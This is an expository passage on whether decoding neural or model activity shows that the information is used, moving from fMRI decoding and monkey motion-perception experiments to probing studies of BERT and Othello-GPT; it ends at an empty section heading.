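Sometimes we can prove from a network's structure that information is unused, as with the final-layer patch tokens in the counting transformer. Without such a proof, an intervention with no effect supports a claim only about the inputs, outputs and combinations tested, and only about effects that the experiment could have detected.

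## Whether decoding brain activity shows what the brain represents

Researchers can record and change any activation in a language model, but in a healthy human brain they can mostly only record activity, and only coarsely. Much of the evidence about what human brains represent therefore comes from decoding, so neuroscientists had to confront early on the difference between information being present in the brain and the brain using it. Hu and colleagues draw on the neuroscientists' debate when they ask researchers to distinguish the two in artificial networks.

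### Multivariate pattern analysis

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Older analyses averaged the signal over all the voxels in a region. Multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) uses the pattern across voxels instead. A region with 500 voxels gives a list of 500 numbers for each trial, and the researcher tries to work out from the list what the person was looking at. The same analysis works on recordings from single neurons.

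*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes three stages of decoding. Researchers first measure the brain's response to each condition, then choose which voxels to analyse. Finally, they train a classifier, usually a linear one, on part of the data and test it on the rest, repeating this until each part has served as the test set. If the average accuracy is reliably above chance, the patterns of activity in those voxels contain information that distinguishes the conditions.

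The founding example is a 2001 study by Haxby and colleagues. According to *The PyMVPA BIDS-App*, a paper on analysis software, people in the scanner saw faces, houses, cats, bottles, scissors, shoes, chairs and scrambled pictures. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* adds that each of the six people completed 12 runs with one 24-second block per category, giving 96 patterns per person. Haxby and colleagues split the data in half and checked whether, for example, the shoe pattern in one half resembled the shoe pattern in the other half more than it resembled the patterns for other categories.

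Many researchers at the time thought one small region, the fusiform face area, was a specialised module for faces. Haxby and colleagues could still distinguish faces after leaving that region out of the analysis, and they found distinct patterns for a category even in areas that responded most strongly to something else. When *MVPA-Light* reanalysed the data with a classifier, the classifier tended to label misclassified faces as cats and misclassified objects as other objects.

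### The decoder's dictum

These results show that information about faces extends beyond the face area. Many researchers would go further and say that the other areas represent faces. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the decoder's dictum. It holds that decoding information from patterns of neural activity "provides strong evidence about what information those patterns represent". They find it in the work of several leading users of MVPA, and reconstruct the reasoning behind it:

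1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from neural activity, the activity contains information about them.
2. If the brain encodes something in patterns of activity, there must be some way to decode it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the rest of the brain can use.
4. A linear classifier approximates the way the brain decodes its own signals, so whatever it can extract is in such a format.
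5. So if a linear classifier can decode something, the brain probably represents it.

In step 4, the classifier stands in for a downstream neuron. Kriegeskorte and Douglas claim only that such a neuron could extract the information, but the dictum is true only if the classifier and the brain rely on the same information.

Ritchie and colleagues reject step 4. Users of MVPA already distrust nonlinear classifiers because such classifiers can extract information that the brain could not. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too, since they use any difference in the data that separates the conditions.

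Their main example is the primary visual cortex, V1, where neurons respond to lines of particular orientations. Neurons with similar preferences cluster in columns, at a scale of about 2 mm in humans. A typical voxel is larger than this, so it should contain a mixture of preferences and respond about equally to every orientation. Yet classifiers decode orientation from V1 well. Each voxel may happen to contain slightly more neurons of one preference, preferences may vary gradually across the whole area, or the classifier may be detecting responses to the edges of the stimulus. V1 does represent orientation, so the dictum is right in this case, but the classifier may be using information that the brain ignores.

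Decoding accuracy can mislead us about which brain regions represent motion. Most neurons in area MT encode the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. But one fMRI study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT, and a later study traced the difference to a response bias present in V1 but not in MT. So trusting only the regions with the best decoding doesn't solve the problem. Failure to decode information also doesn't show that it is absent. In one part of the macaque brain, single neurons clearly distinguish individual faces, but a classifier using fMRI could not.

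These examples depend partly on the way fMRI pools the activity of thousands of neurons. They count less against decoding from individual neurons, and less still against probing artificial networks, where the probe receives the same activations as later layers. All three methods still share a problem, because a linear classifier uses whatever information improves its accuracy and may weight its inputs differently from the next stage.

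### The experimenter as receiver

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, make a related objection by going back to Shannon's theory of communication, in which a signal passes from a transmitter to a receiver. In a thermostat, the current in the wire is information because the heater responds to it. If the heater responded only to the timing of pulses, someone who measured the average current would be measuring the wrong thing. They argue that neuroimaging usually treats the experimenter as the receiver, when the important question is what other parts of the cortex can receive.

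Anatomy shows how different these receivers can be. A neuron in V2, the next visual area, gets input from only a small part of V1, while a decoder often combines voxels from all over V1. Suppose, with made-up figures, that V1 has 1,000 voxels with independent noise, and that each responds to two orientations with a difference of only a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The best classifier would be right 52% of the time with one voxel and 94% of the time with all 1,000. With ten voxels, it would be right only 56% of the time. An experimenter could therefore decode orientation almost perfectly from signals that tell any one receiver very little. (Real neurons receive spikes, not voxel signals, so this illustrates only the effect of combining many weak differences.)

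A second example concerns maps in the visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring places in the visual field. An experimenter can tell where an object is from where the activity is, but it isn't obvious how a neuron elsewhere could use the fact that two of these neurons are close together. De-Wit and colleagues mention DF, a patient with brain damage who had severe difficulty judging where objects were in relation to each other, although researchers could reconstruct the map in DF's V1. This shows that a decodable map is not enough for spatial judgement. However, the damage may have affected whatever would normally read the map, so healthy people could still be using it.

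The objection doesn't apply when the experimenter is the intended receiver of the information. Hebart and Baker (2017) distinguish decoding for practical prediction from decoding to interpret brain function. Brain-computer interfaces and tests of whether a patient in a coma is conscious need only prediction.

### What controls can reveal without an intervention

Some mistaken claims about representation can be caught with recordings alone. Pohl and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence into four relations: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. For a neural response *r* and a feature *s*, two of the measures are

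sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*) and specificity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*).

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes, and researchers usually approximate it by how well a decoder performs. Specificity is the share of the response's variation that the feature explains. They usually approximate this with an encoding model, which predicts the response from the feature. Invariance to another feature *n* is

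1 − *I*(*n*; *r* | *s*) / *H*(*r* | *s*),

which falls below 1 if *n* explains some of the variation in the response that *s* leaves over.

These measures can correct the mistaken label in the toy network, where *h*₁ copies *a*, and *a* agrees with *b* on 90% of inputs. The invariance of *h*₁ to *a* is 0, because *a* explains everything about *h*₁ that *b* does not. Once we hold *a* fixed, *h*₁ carries no information about *b*. The sensitivity of *h*₁ to *b* is 0.53, which on its own might suggest a moderately good representation of *b*. A researcher could discover the mistake without intervening on the network, provided that *a* was among the features considered. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a brain response that tracks the colour of apples but seems to track their ripeness.

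For the idle unit *h*₂, however, sensitivity and specificity to *b* are both 1. Only functionality, which requires the system to use the response, distinguishes *h*₂ from a unit that affects the system's output.

A decoder's weights are also poor evidence about causes. Suppose a stimulus *s* is +1 or −1, one voxel's signal is *s* + *n*, and another's is just the noise *n*. Subtracting the second signal from the first recovers *s* exactly, so the best decoder gives the second voxel a large weight even though the stimulus has no effect on it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe this kind of noise cancellation. An encoding model would show that the second voxel doesn't respond to the stimulus.

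*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) argues that the causal conclusions a model supports depend on the type of experiment as well as on whether the model is an encoding or a decoding model. It gives separate rules for experiments based on stimuli and experiments based on responses, and shows that comparing an encoding and a decoding model of the same data can reveal more about causes. When experimenters assign stimuli at random, a reliable difference in brain activity must be an effect of the stimuli. They don't assign a person's responses at random, so activity that accompanies a response may cause it or share a cause with it.

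### Linking decoded patterns to behaviour

Behaviour can help show which information the brain uses, because it depends on how the brain decodes its own signals rather than on the experimenter's classifier. In a 2007 study by Williams and colleagues, people judged the shape category of objects while in the scanner. A classifier could decode the category from several visual areas. It succeeded in the lateral occipital cortex only on trials that the person got right, but its success in earlier visual areas did not depend on whether the person was right. This suggests that only the lateral occipital patterns contributed to the person's answer.

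Ritchie and colleagues accept a correlation with behaviour as evidence but don't think it is enough. For instance, activity in V1 can predict whether someone sees a visual illusion, but they hold that V1 represents only simple features such as orientation. A region may contain information that later areas must reformat before they can use it, and the information in its original format will still correlate with behaviour. They propose using a psychological model to predict behaviour from the structure of the activity patterns.

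One such method is the distance-to-bound approach, which *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics* sets out. If a linear classifier has weights *w* and offset *c*, a pattern *x* lies at a distance of

|*w*·*x* + *c*| / |*w*|

from the classifier's boundary. Models of decision-making treat evidence near a boundary as ambiguous, and people respond more slowly to ambiguous evidence. So if the brain divides the patterns roughly as the classifier does, people should be faster to categorise objects whose patterns lie further from the boundary.

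### Where decodable categories predict reaction times

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, applied this method across the brain. They used two existing fMRI datasets, each from 15 people, one with 92 pictures of objects and the other with 118. For each way of categorising the pictures, 50 other people sorted them online as fast as they could. The researchers trained a classifier on the local pattern of activity around every voxel. They recorded where the classifier could decode the category and where distance from its boundary predicted reaction times.

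| Categories | Voxels with decodable category | Voxels that predicted reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate (first dataset) | 11,745 | Animate 6,410; inanimate 0 |
| Face or body (first dataset) | 10,661 | Face 226; body 0 |
| Human or animal (first dataset) | 4,863 | Human 0; animal 0 |
| Animate or inanimate (second dataset) | 8,824 | Animate 2,015; inanimate 0 |
| Food or not food (second dataset) | 1,092 | Food 0; not food 154 |

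A classifier could decode whether an object was animate from activity throughout the ventral stream, the series of areas involved in recognising objects. The share of each area that predicted reaction times rose from the earlier areas to the later ones. In the second dataset, a classifier could also decode the category from prefrontal cortex, but distances from the classifier's boundary there did not predict reaction times.

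The gap between the two columns doesn't measure how much information the brain leaves unused. A voxel scores zero if its correlation isn't statistically significant, and the second dataset had only 27 animate pictures for detecting a correlation. Grootswagers and colleagues also warn that the brain might use the information for another task, or combine signals over larger areas than their classifiers did. The zeros for inanimate objects are also hard to interpret. People may decide that something is inanimate simply because they find no evidence that it is animate, and its distance from the boundary would then mean little.

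### Why predicting behaviour falls short of causation

The positive results have limits too. The people in the scanner were doing an unrelated task, and other people supplied the reaction times, so the recorded activity can't have caused the recorded responses. The study shows only that pictures people categorise quickly also tend to produce patterns far from the boundary. A picture's colour, size or typicality could produce both effects. Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, point out that earlier studies of this kind had not controlled for shape. Their own study varied shape and animacy independently and still found that neural distance correlated with reaction times, which rules out shape as the explanation.

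Recording activity and behaviour from the same person on the same trial would be better, but not decisive. If the toy network had a third hidden unit that copied *a* but had an output weight of zero, that unit would predict the output perfectly without affecting it. It would even predict the network's mistakes if the output were supposed to equal *b*. Pohl and colleagues describe the equivalent in a brain, where one area receives spillover from the area that drives the decision.

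Predicting a movement from a brain area's activity before the movement begins doesn't show that the area produced it. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) note in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* that the motor cortex may send a copy of its commands to the area that handles touch and body position. A decoder could then predict an upcoming movement from that area's activity, although the commands came from the motor cortex.

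Experimenters can at least rule out the stimulus as a common cause by keeping it the same. A flat image of a rotating transparent cylinder seems to turn first one way and then the other. Pohl and colleagues cite a study in which activity in brain area MT predicted which direction the observer reported. The image favoured neither direction, so it could not explain the match. Another brain area could still have driven both MT and the report, and Pohl and colleagues conclude that no observational data can exclude such an unrecorded cause.

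Ritchie and colleagues don't ask for conclusive proof, and a match between neural distances and reaction times is better evidence that the brain uses the information than decoding alone. But Grootswagers and colleagues, whose results provide some of that evidence, claim only that the information is in a format the brain could use. They suggest that later studies intervene on the areas identified in their maps, for example with magnetic pulses applied through the skull.

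## Experiments on which information the brain uses

Researchers can silence or stimulate a brain area in monkeys, mice and birds and see whether behaviour changes. They have done this extensively for the simple task of judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. A decoder can read a monkey's decision from several brain areas, but the effect of silencing an area varies greatly from one to another.

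### Neurons as sensitive as the monkey

In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (1990), Newsome, Britten and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to report the direction in which flickering dots moved. On each trial, some percentage of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the rest reappeared at random places. The monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two lights, and got a drink if it was right. The monkey's threshold was the percentage of dots that had to move together for it to be right 82% of the time.

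The experimenters recorded from MT, a visual area where more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion. To compare a neuron with the monkey, they imagined a partner neuron that preferred the opposite direction, and took the preferred direction of whichever neuron fired more as the answer. For one neuron, this rule had a threshold of 4.4%, while the monkey's threshold on the same trials was 6.1%. The neuron's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's for 76% of the 60 neurons tested. MT therefore contains information precise enough to explain the monkey's judgements, but this decoding result doesn't show that the monkey uses it.

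Damaging MT provided evidence that the brain uses the information there. After the experimenters destroyed 2–3 mm² of it with a toxin, thresholds rose three- to eightfold on the affected side of the visual field. Thresholds on the other side did not change, nor did the monkey's ability to judge the orientation of a faint, stationary pattern. With daily practice, the monkey recovered within a week. In another monkey, destroying all of MT on one side of the brain caused a permanent but smaller loss, so other pathways could partly compensate. Newsome and colleagues add that damage alone can't show what MT contributes, because MT might in principle supply only a general drive to another area that carries the direction signals.

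### Stimulating neurons to change the judgement

Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, tested whether monkeys rely on direction signals in MT. If they do, stimulating neurons that prefer upward motion should make the monkeys report upward motion more often. Neighbouring neurons in MT tend to prefer the same direction, so a weak current from an electrode can activate a group of them. The experimenters switched on the current in half the trials.

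According to Newsome and colleagues, the current in one experiment shifted the monkey's choices as much as if another 7.7% of the dots had moved in the neurons' preferred direction, and in another, the shift was equivalent to 20.1% of the dots. The current caused a statistically significant shift at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 the shift was towards the preferred direction. If each shift had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 29 out of 30 going that way would have been about 1 in 35 million.

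The effects were also local. Stimulating two sites that were 250 micrometres apart and preferred opposite directions biased the monkey's judgements in opposite directions. The effect shrank or disappeared when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered.

An electric current may make neurons fire in patterns that no picture would produce, so stimulation could change the monkeys' judgements through something like a dormant pathway. But damaging part of the same area impaired the same judgement, which makes this explanation less likely. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that monkeys use MT's direction signals in this task. They don't show that all motion perception depends on MT, and Newsome and colleagues deliberately chose a display that suited MT's neurons.

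### Seven criteria for linking neurons to perception

Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, give seven criteria for claiming that some set of neurons plays a critical role in a perception:

1. Researchers measure and analyse the neurons' responses and the animal's responses in comparable ways.
2. During the task, the neurons respond differently to the stimuli that the animal has to tell apart.
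3. These differences are reliable enough to account for the animal's precision.
4. When the same stimulus is repeated, variation in the neurons' firing predicts the animal's judgement.
5. Interfering with the neurons' firing changes the judgement.
6. The neurons' firing does not depend on which movement the animal uses to report its judgement.
7. Removing some or all of the neurons, even temporarily, impairs perception, "however slight or transient" the impairment.

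Parker and Newsome call these criteria idealised and think that confidence in a link should grow as neurons satisfy more of them. Decoding the stimulus is relevant to criteria 2 and 3, but testing criteria 5 and 7 requires an intervention.

Researchers usually test criterion 4 by measuring choice probability. They present the same stimulus repeatedly and sort the trials by which direction the monkey chose. If one trial is drawn at random from each group, the choice probability is the probability that the neuron fired more on the trial where the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction. Suppose a neuron fired 3 and 5 times on two trials where the monkey chose its preferred direction, and 2 and 4 times on two trials where the monkey chose the other. The preferred-direction trial had more firing in three of the four possible pairings, so the choice probability is 0.75. A neuron with no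 relation to the choice would have a choice probability of 0.5.

A high choice probability, like a high probe score, does not prove that the brain uses the signal. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* notes that the signal may come from higher areas instead of contributing to the choice. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) tries to separate these two possibilities by calculating choice probability from local electrical activity before and after silencing local neurons.

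### An area that predicts the choice better and matters less

The lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, is active when a monkey plans an eye movement. While the monkey watches the dots, the firing rates of many LIP neurons gradually rise or fall, and they change faster when the motion is stronger. This looks like a running total of the evidence, and many researchers thought that LIP either computed this total or reflected it.

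In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from both areas in two monkeys and then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. The display used patches of moving stripes instead of dots, though a smaller test with dots gave similar results for LIP. Using electrodes beside the injection, the researchers confirmed that neurons had stopped firing within an estimated radius of at least 2.5 mm.

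They modelled the probability that the monkey would choose one of the two targets as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*x* − *α*))),

where *x* is the strength of the motion towards that target, *β* is the monkey's sensitivity to motion and *α* measures its bias.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Change in sensitivity | −68.5% | −3.7% (not statistically significant) |

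If motion were strong enough for an unbiased monkey to normally be right 90% of the time, the average loss of sensitivity from silencing MT would reduce its accuracy to 67%, while the average loss from silencing LIP would reduce it only to 89%. Silencing LIP did not bias the monkeys' choices either.

So LIP predicted the monkey's choices better than MT did, but had much less effect on them. Part of the gap in choice probability may come from how Katz and colleagues measured it. According to their methods, they counted MT spikes throughout the motion, but LIP spikes in a 400-millisecond window shortly before the eye movement, when the monkey was closer to responding. This difference in timing doesn't affect the results of silencing the two areas.

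As a positive control, the monkey did a separate task in which it could look at either of two remembered targets for a reward. Silencing LIP made the monkey choose the target on the opposite side of the visual field less often and made its eye movements to that side less accurate. The drug therefore affected behaviour, but not the motion judgement. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's decision signals may be feedback from elsewhere or a result of extensive training. They accept that LIP might contribute to the judgement alongside other areas that can support it without LIP.

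### The dispute about compensation

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) argue that this last possibility deserves more weight. They first mapped the part of LIP that is active while a monkey plans an eye movement, then silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

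In the first 100 trials after the first silencing, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced neurons less often than before. This bias usually faded within about 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from session to session. Two monkeys still ignored treats on the affected side at the end of a session, so they had compensated in the trained task but not generally.

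Jeurissen and colleagues suspect Katz and colleagues silenced only some of the relevant neurons, which would have made the effect weaker and compensation faster. They also think the conspicuous moving patches in the earlier display may have made the monkeys less likely to add up evidence over time. If so, there was little reason to expect LIP to matter.

Katz and colleagues had looked for compensation and found no change in performance over a session or across sessions. They also found none in 13 sessions in which they tested the monkey during the injection as well. These results weaken the objection about speed, but not the one about how much of LIP they silenced.

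The later study doesn't show that LIP adds up the evidence, either. It consistently found a bias against one side, but the effect on sensitivity varied between monkeys. Damage to a system that directs attention or eye movements to that side could produce the same bias. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that we should also expect a bias if LIP does represent the evidence, because the undamaged LIP in the other hemisphere still represents the evidence for both choices. Both accounts therefore predict the result, so we can't use it to tell which is correct.

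A better test puts both targets on the same side of the visual field, so that the choice depends more on one hemisphere. Katz and colleagues ran this test in six sessions and found no clear effect. Repeating the test with more of LIP silenced, and analysing the first hundred trials separately, would address both sides' concerns.

Silencing other areas can have more distinctive effects. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports that silencing the superior colliculus, a midbrain area connected to LIP, slowed decisions most when the motion was weak. One would expect this pattern if the monkey needed more evidence before deciding, but not if silencing caused a general delay in moving the eyes.

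### Information about the stimulus that reaches the choice

In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) argue that a feature of neural activity is part of the code for a task only if it carries information about the stimulus and the animal uses that information to choose. They call information that meets both conditions intersection information, and propose a measure of it that combines decoding the stimulus with predicting the choice.

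Suppose an animal has to go left for a green light and right for a blue one, and the two are equally common. The timing of a neuron's spikes indicates the right colour on 90% of trials, and the number of spikes does so on 80%. Later areas respond only to the number, so the animal is right on 80% of trials. If the timing and the number go wrong independently, 1,000 trials will on average divide like this:

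| | Animal right | Animal wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Timing indicates the right colour | 720 | 180 |
| Timing indicates the wrong colour | 80 | 20 |

The animal is right 80% of the time in both rows. Once we know the colour of the light, also knowing the timing of the spikes doesn't help us predict what the animal will do. A decoder would still do better with the timing of the spikes than with their number.

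The simplest version of the measure is the probability that the feature indicates the right stimulus and the animal also chooses correctly. For timing, this is 0.72, which equals the chance level of 0.9 × 0.8. For the number of spikes, it is 0.80, while chance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so only the number of spikes has intersection information above chance.

A pair of neurons can predict both the stimulus and the choice without helping the animal choose correctly. Suppose both neurons fire more for blue than for green, but the animal goes right whenever the first fires more than the second. Responses of 12 and 10 to blue would make it go right, and so would responses of 7 and 5 to green. The sum of the responses indicates the colour, and the difference determines the choice. If the difference is unrelated to the colour, the animal will choose correctly only half the time.

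### Testing the overlap with light

Intersection information calculated from recordings can still be misleading. If the timing and number of spikes in the first example tended to give errors on the same trials, the intersection information for timing would be above chance even though the brain didn't use it. Panzeri and colleagues therefore recommend using recordings to form a hypothesis and interventions to test it.

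Optogenetics suits this purpose because it lets researchers control genetically modified neurons with light. In the example, they could impose early or late spikes while keeping the number constant, then vary the number while keeping the timing constant. For each pattern, they would work out which colour a decoder would output and check whether the animal chose accordingly. Only changes in the number should affect its choices.

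O'Connor and colleagues tested which information mice use when they locate a pole with their whiskers. As Panzeri and colleagues describe the 2013 study, both the rate and the timing of spikes in the touch cortex carried information about the pole's position and the mouse's choice. Stimulating neurons with light when the whiskers crossed an empty spot made mice respond as if a pole were there. Delaying the light, so that spikes came at different times relative to the whisker movement, made little difference. This suggests that the mice used the rate of the spikes rather than their timing.

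The brain may use different information in another task. When rats distinguished textures with their whiskers, both the timing and the number of spikes had intersection information, and timing had more. When Panzeri and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested with an intervention whether the rats used timing. They warn that shining light on all the neurons at once would be a poor test, because nearby neurons differ in their timing and the light would erase those differences. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that the animal doesn't use timing. They could also overestimate a feature's importance if they imposed patterns that rarely occur naturally, so Panzeri and colleagues suggest giving more weight to patterns that are common during the task.

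### When silencing overstates or understates an area's role

Panzeri and colleagues also distinguish instructive areas, which supply the information needed for a task, from permissive areas, which affect performance without supplying that information. An area that keeps an animal attentive would be permissive. Silencing either kind can impair performance.

The zebra finch experiments that Hu and colleagues describe, including work by Otchy and colleagues in 2015, show how difficult it can be to tell whether silencing a brain area affects behavior directly or by disturbing other circuits. Sudden silencing affected the birds' song, but the song recovered after permanent damage, so Hu and colleagues attributed the effect of silencing to disturbance of other circuits.

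But monkeys with damage to MT also recovered, and researchers didn't conclude that MT was irrelevant to judging motion. Recovery can mean that an area never contributed to the task, or that another area learned to take over. For MT, the main reason to favour the second explanation is that stimulating its neurons shifted the monkeys' judgements towards the direction of motion those neurons preferred.

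Experiments on mouse motor cortex by Li and colleagues (2016) illustrate the opposite risk. The activity that precedes a movement recovered after they silenced one hemisphere, but not after they silenced both. This activity had three possible explanations: each hemisphere might maintain it alone, both might maintain copies, or each might need the other. Hu and colleagues interpret the results as showing two partly redundant systems, either of which can maintain the activity and restore it in the other. If so, silencing only one side would understate what the area does.

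Both studies of LIP silenced it in only one hemisphere. Putting both targets on one side reduces the other hemisphere's role but may not eliminate it, so the evidence that monkeys can do without LIP in one hemisphere is stronger than the evidence that they can do without it in both.

### What widespread decoding does to the inference

Jeurissen and colleagues list five parts of the brain where neurons represent both the monkey's choice and the deliberation before it: LIP, two areas of frontal cortex, the striatum and the superior colliculus. In 2025, the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience groups, published recordings from across the brains of mice that turned a wheel to report where a pattern had appeared. Activity almost everywhere in the brain correlated with the coming movement.

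Decoding a variable from a brain area is weaker evidence of that area's role when the variable can also be decoded from many other areas. Suppose 10% of brain areas contribute to a choice, and a decoder can read the choice from all of them. If it can also read the choice from 10% of the other areas, an area where it succeeds has a 53% probability of contributing, up from 10%. If it can read the choice from 90% of the others, the probability rises only to 11%. The decoder's dictum is therefore especially unreliable for choices and movements, whose signals reach much of the brain.

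## Published claims about what language models represent, and how they fared

Researchers can both probe a language model and intervene on it, so they can often test a published claim about what it represents in ways the original study didn't. The five claims below were originally based on different kinds of evidence. Some have held up much better than others, and narrower versions of most of the five are well supported.

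### BERT and the classical language pipeline

Older language software often tagged parts of speech first, then parsed the grammar, then worked out who did what to whom, and finally determined which words referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported the same order in BERT, writing in the abstract of *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that "the regions responsible for each step appear in the expected sequence".

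Their evidence came from probes for eight properties. One measure let a probe combine all the layers and recorded which layers it weighted most. The other gave the probe one more layer at a time and recorded the gain in its score, Δₗ, at each layer *l*. They summarised the gains as an expected layer:

Σ *l*Δₗ ÷ Σ Δₗ.

If a score rose by 6 points at layer 1, 3 at layer 2 and 1 at layer 10, the expected layer would be (6 + 6 + 10) ÷ 10 = 2.2.

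Neither measure involves BERT's own predictions. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that finding a pattern with a probe "does not tell us how it is used". But in their results they describe part-of-speech tags as "processed earliest", and in the abstract on Google's research site they say they explore "the computation performed at each layer". They also found that individual sentences could depart from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place, and labelled it as an organisation, the sports team, only after they had labelled it as the one being "smoked".

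In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) reanalysed the published scores. The expected layer correlated strongly with the pipeline order (0.93), but the measure based on the probe's weights did not (0.32, not statistically significant). For six of the eight properties, the largest gain came at the first layer. The gains for the most semantic properties were spread over nearly all the layers, which raises the expected layer even if the late layers play no special role. Niu and colleagues call the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive", because the scores fit equally well with a network that handles grammar and meaning in parallel.

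Probing other models also gave less tidy results. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) found information about parts of speech in many layers of a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models. Linear probes for a word's dictionary form were generally less accurate in later layers, but probes for its inflection, such as tense or number, were about equally accurate in all layers.

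These studies test where information can be read from BERT. They don't test whether BERT uses it there, and amnesic probing had already shown that probe accuracy is a poor guide to use. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) partly revived the pipeline claim with an intervention. Penn also co-wrote the 2022 critique. The paper calls a token's vector a magnet if its angles to the other vectors in the text predict their lengths. A magnet is repelling if vectors pointing the same way as it tend to be short, and attracting if they tend to be long. In early layers, the repelling magnets are mostly function words, such as "the" and "was".

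In versions of BERT trained for particular tasks, zeroing strong magnets at the first layer reduced accuracy at tagging parts of speech to 7%, compared with 74% after zeroing the same number of random tokens. Accuracy at judging whether a review was favourable fell to 61%, compared with 78%. Zeroing attracting magnets at the last layer reduced accuracy on reviews to 70%, compared with 90%, and hardly affected tagging.

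This is better evidence than a probe's score that early layers matter more for one grammatical task and late layers for one task about meaning. But zeroing a token removes all the information it carries, not just the grammatical information. The results also don't show that the later stages build on the earlier ones, as they would in a pipeline. At the second layer, zeroing magnets reduced tagging accuracy to 11% but left accuracy on reviews at 81%, close to the 84% when random tokens were zeroed. Judging a review may take little grammar, though, which would make it a poor test of the pipeline.

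### Othello-GPT's board

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but after training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues claimed that the model represents the current state of the board and uses this representation to predict moves, and that the representation is "nonlinear in an essential way".

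Nonlinear probes classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, while the error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* raises the possibility that a nonlinear probe reads only the list of moves from the activations and computes the board itself. Results from an untrained copy of the network count against this. Its activations should also preserve information about the moves, but nonlinear probes trained on them misclassified about 25% of squares.

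Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the probe reported a different disc on one square, and checked whether the model predicted the moves legal on the altered board. The model's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors relative to the altered board before the change and 0.12 after it, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. For altered boards that no legal game could reach, the average after the change was 0.06.

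The claim about nonlinearity did not last. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move, or "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at its best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
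| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

We can see why the labels matter by writing "mine" as +1, "yours" as −1, black's turn as +1 and white's turn as −1. A disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear probe can't compute a product, just as it couldn't tell whether *a* and *b* agreed in the toy network. The earlier linear probes failed because researchers had trained them to predict "black" or "white" instead of "mine" or "yours".

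Nanda and colleagues also changed the board by simply adding a "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors, about the same as the original method.

This claim has the best support of any in this section. A dormant pathway could explain a changed move, but it would be unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves for a thousand different alterations. The claim also fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that probes read a square better when it affects the next legal moves.

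The represented board does not explain everything the model does, though. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so the model may use a simpler rule. Changing the represented board in the second half of the game still worked (0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the change), so they suggest that several mechanisms operate at the same time.

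Later accounts often leave this out. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites Nanda and colleagues for a two-step procedure in which the model updates the board and then uses it to predict moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models and reported "considerably stronger evidence" that such models learn the board. That evidence comes from probing and from similarities between the models, so it supports the claim that the information is present more than the claim that the models use it.

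### Space and time

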